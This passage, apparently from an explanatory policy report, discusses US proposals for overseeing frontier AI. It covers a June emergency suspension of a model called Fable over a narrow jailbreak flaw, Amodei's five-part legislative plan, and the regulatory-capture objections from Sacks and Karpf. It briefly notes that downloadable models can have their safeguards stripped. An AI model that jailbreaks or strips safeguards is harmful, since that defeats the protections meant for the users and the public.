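Under these rules, an emergency review that began on 12 June would have ended on 15 June, and the written decision would have been due by mid-July. The actual suspension had ended by then, so the deadlines alone would not have helped the freight company. Rasser's limits on the remedy would have made more difference, because a narrow jailbreak would normally lead to a repair and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. If the agency had agreed with Anthropic that the flaw was narrow, Fable could have stayed online.

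Judicial review would mainly help the developer, which has the money and the evidence to sue. Its customers abroad would depend on it to sue on their behalf, and it might prefer to settle. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe, and AI developers could make a similar promise in their contracts. Rasser also wants allied governments to recognise the agency's findings and suggests adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan to the existing network of testers. Brazil is not on that list, but Congress could still give it a small role by letting foreign governments and customers submit evidence to the agency.

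### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined American legislation with five parts. Stanton sets them out:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release or even the training of a model.
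- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block a model would come with a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process was missing in June, but Amodei leaves the details to Congress. Some sensitive information would go only to evaluators or regulators, so a foreign customer might receive a decision without the full reasons.

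Under the rule, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model to help build the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. The rule alone would not stop the company from selling the model during the wait, so customers in São Paulo might notice only that later models arrived more slowly.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argues that the rules create fixed costs that large developers can absorb but companies with many small custom models cannot. For example, a compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

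The strength of Sacks's objection depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, and a high enough threshold would exempt the small custom models that Sacks has in mind. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If Congress covered those too, the objection would be much stronger.

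*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a different conflict of interest. Responding to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. An industry-wide limit on pace could protect its lead. The waiting period would protect it less, because it would apply first to whichever company had the strongest new model. Anthropic has also put itself at some disadvantage by delaying the training of its next model from November to January.

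Rasser argues that the present system is already open to capture. The June order began with a private report from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury secretary, and officials acted on it without a public record or independent confirmation. An agency with fixed terms for its leaders, public funding and published findings would be harder to influence in this way. It would need far more people than the roughly 30 at CAISI. With so few, it would depend on the developers for much of its evidence, and a customer in Brazil would have little reason to trust its findings more than the developers' own claims.
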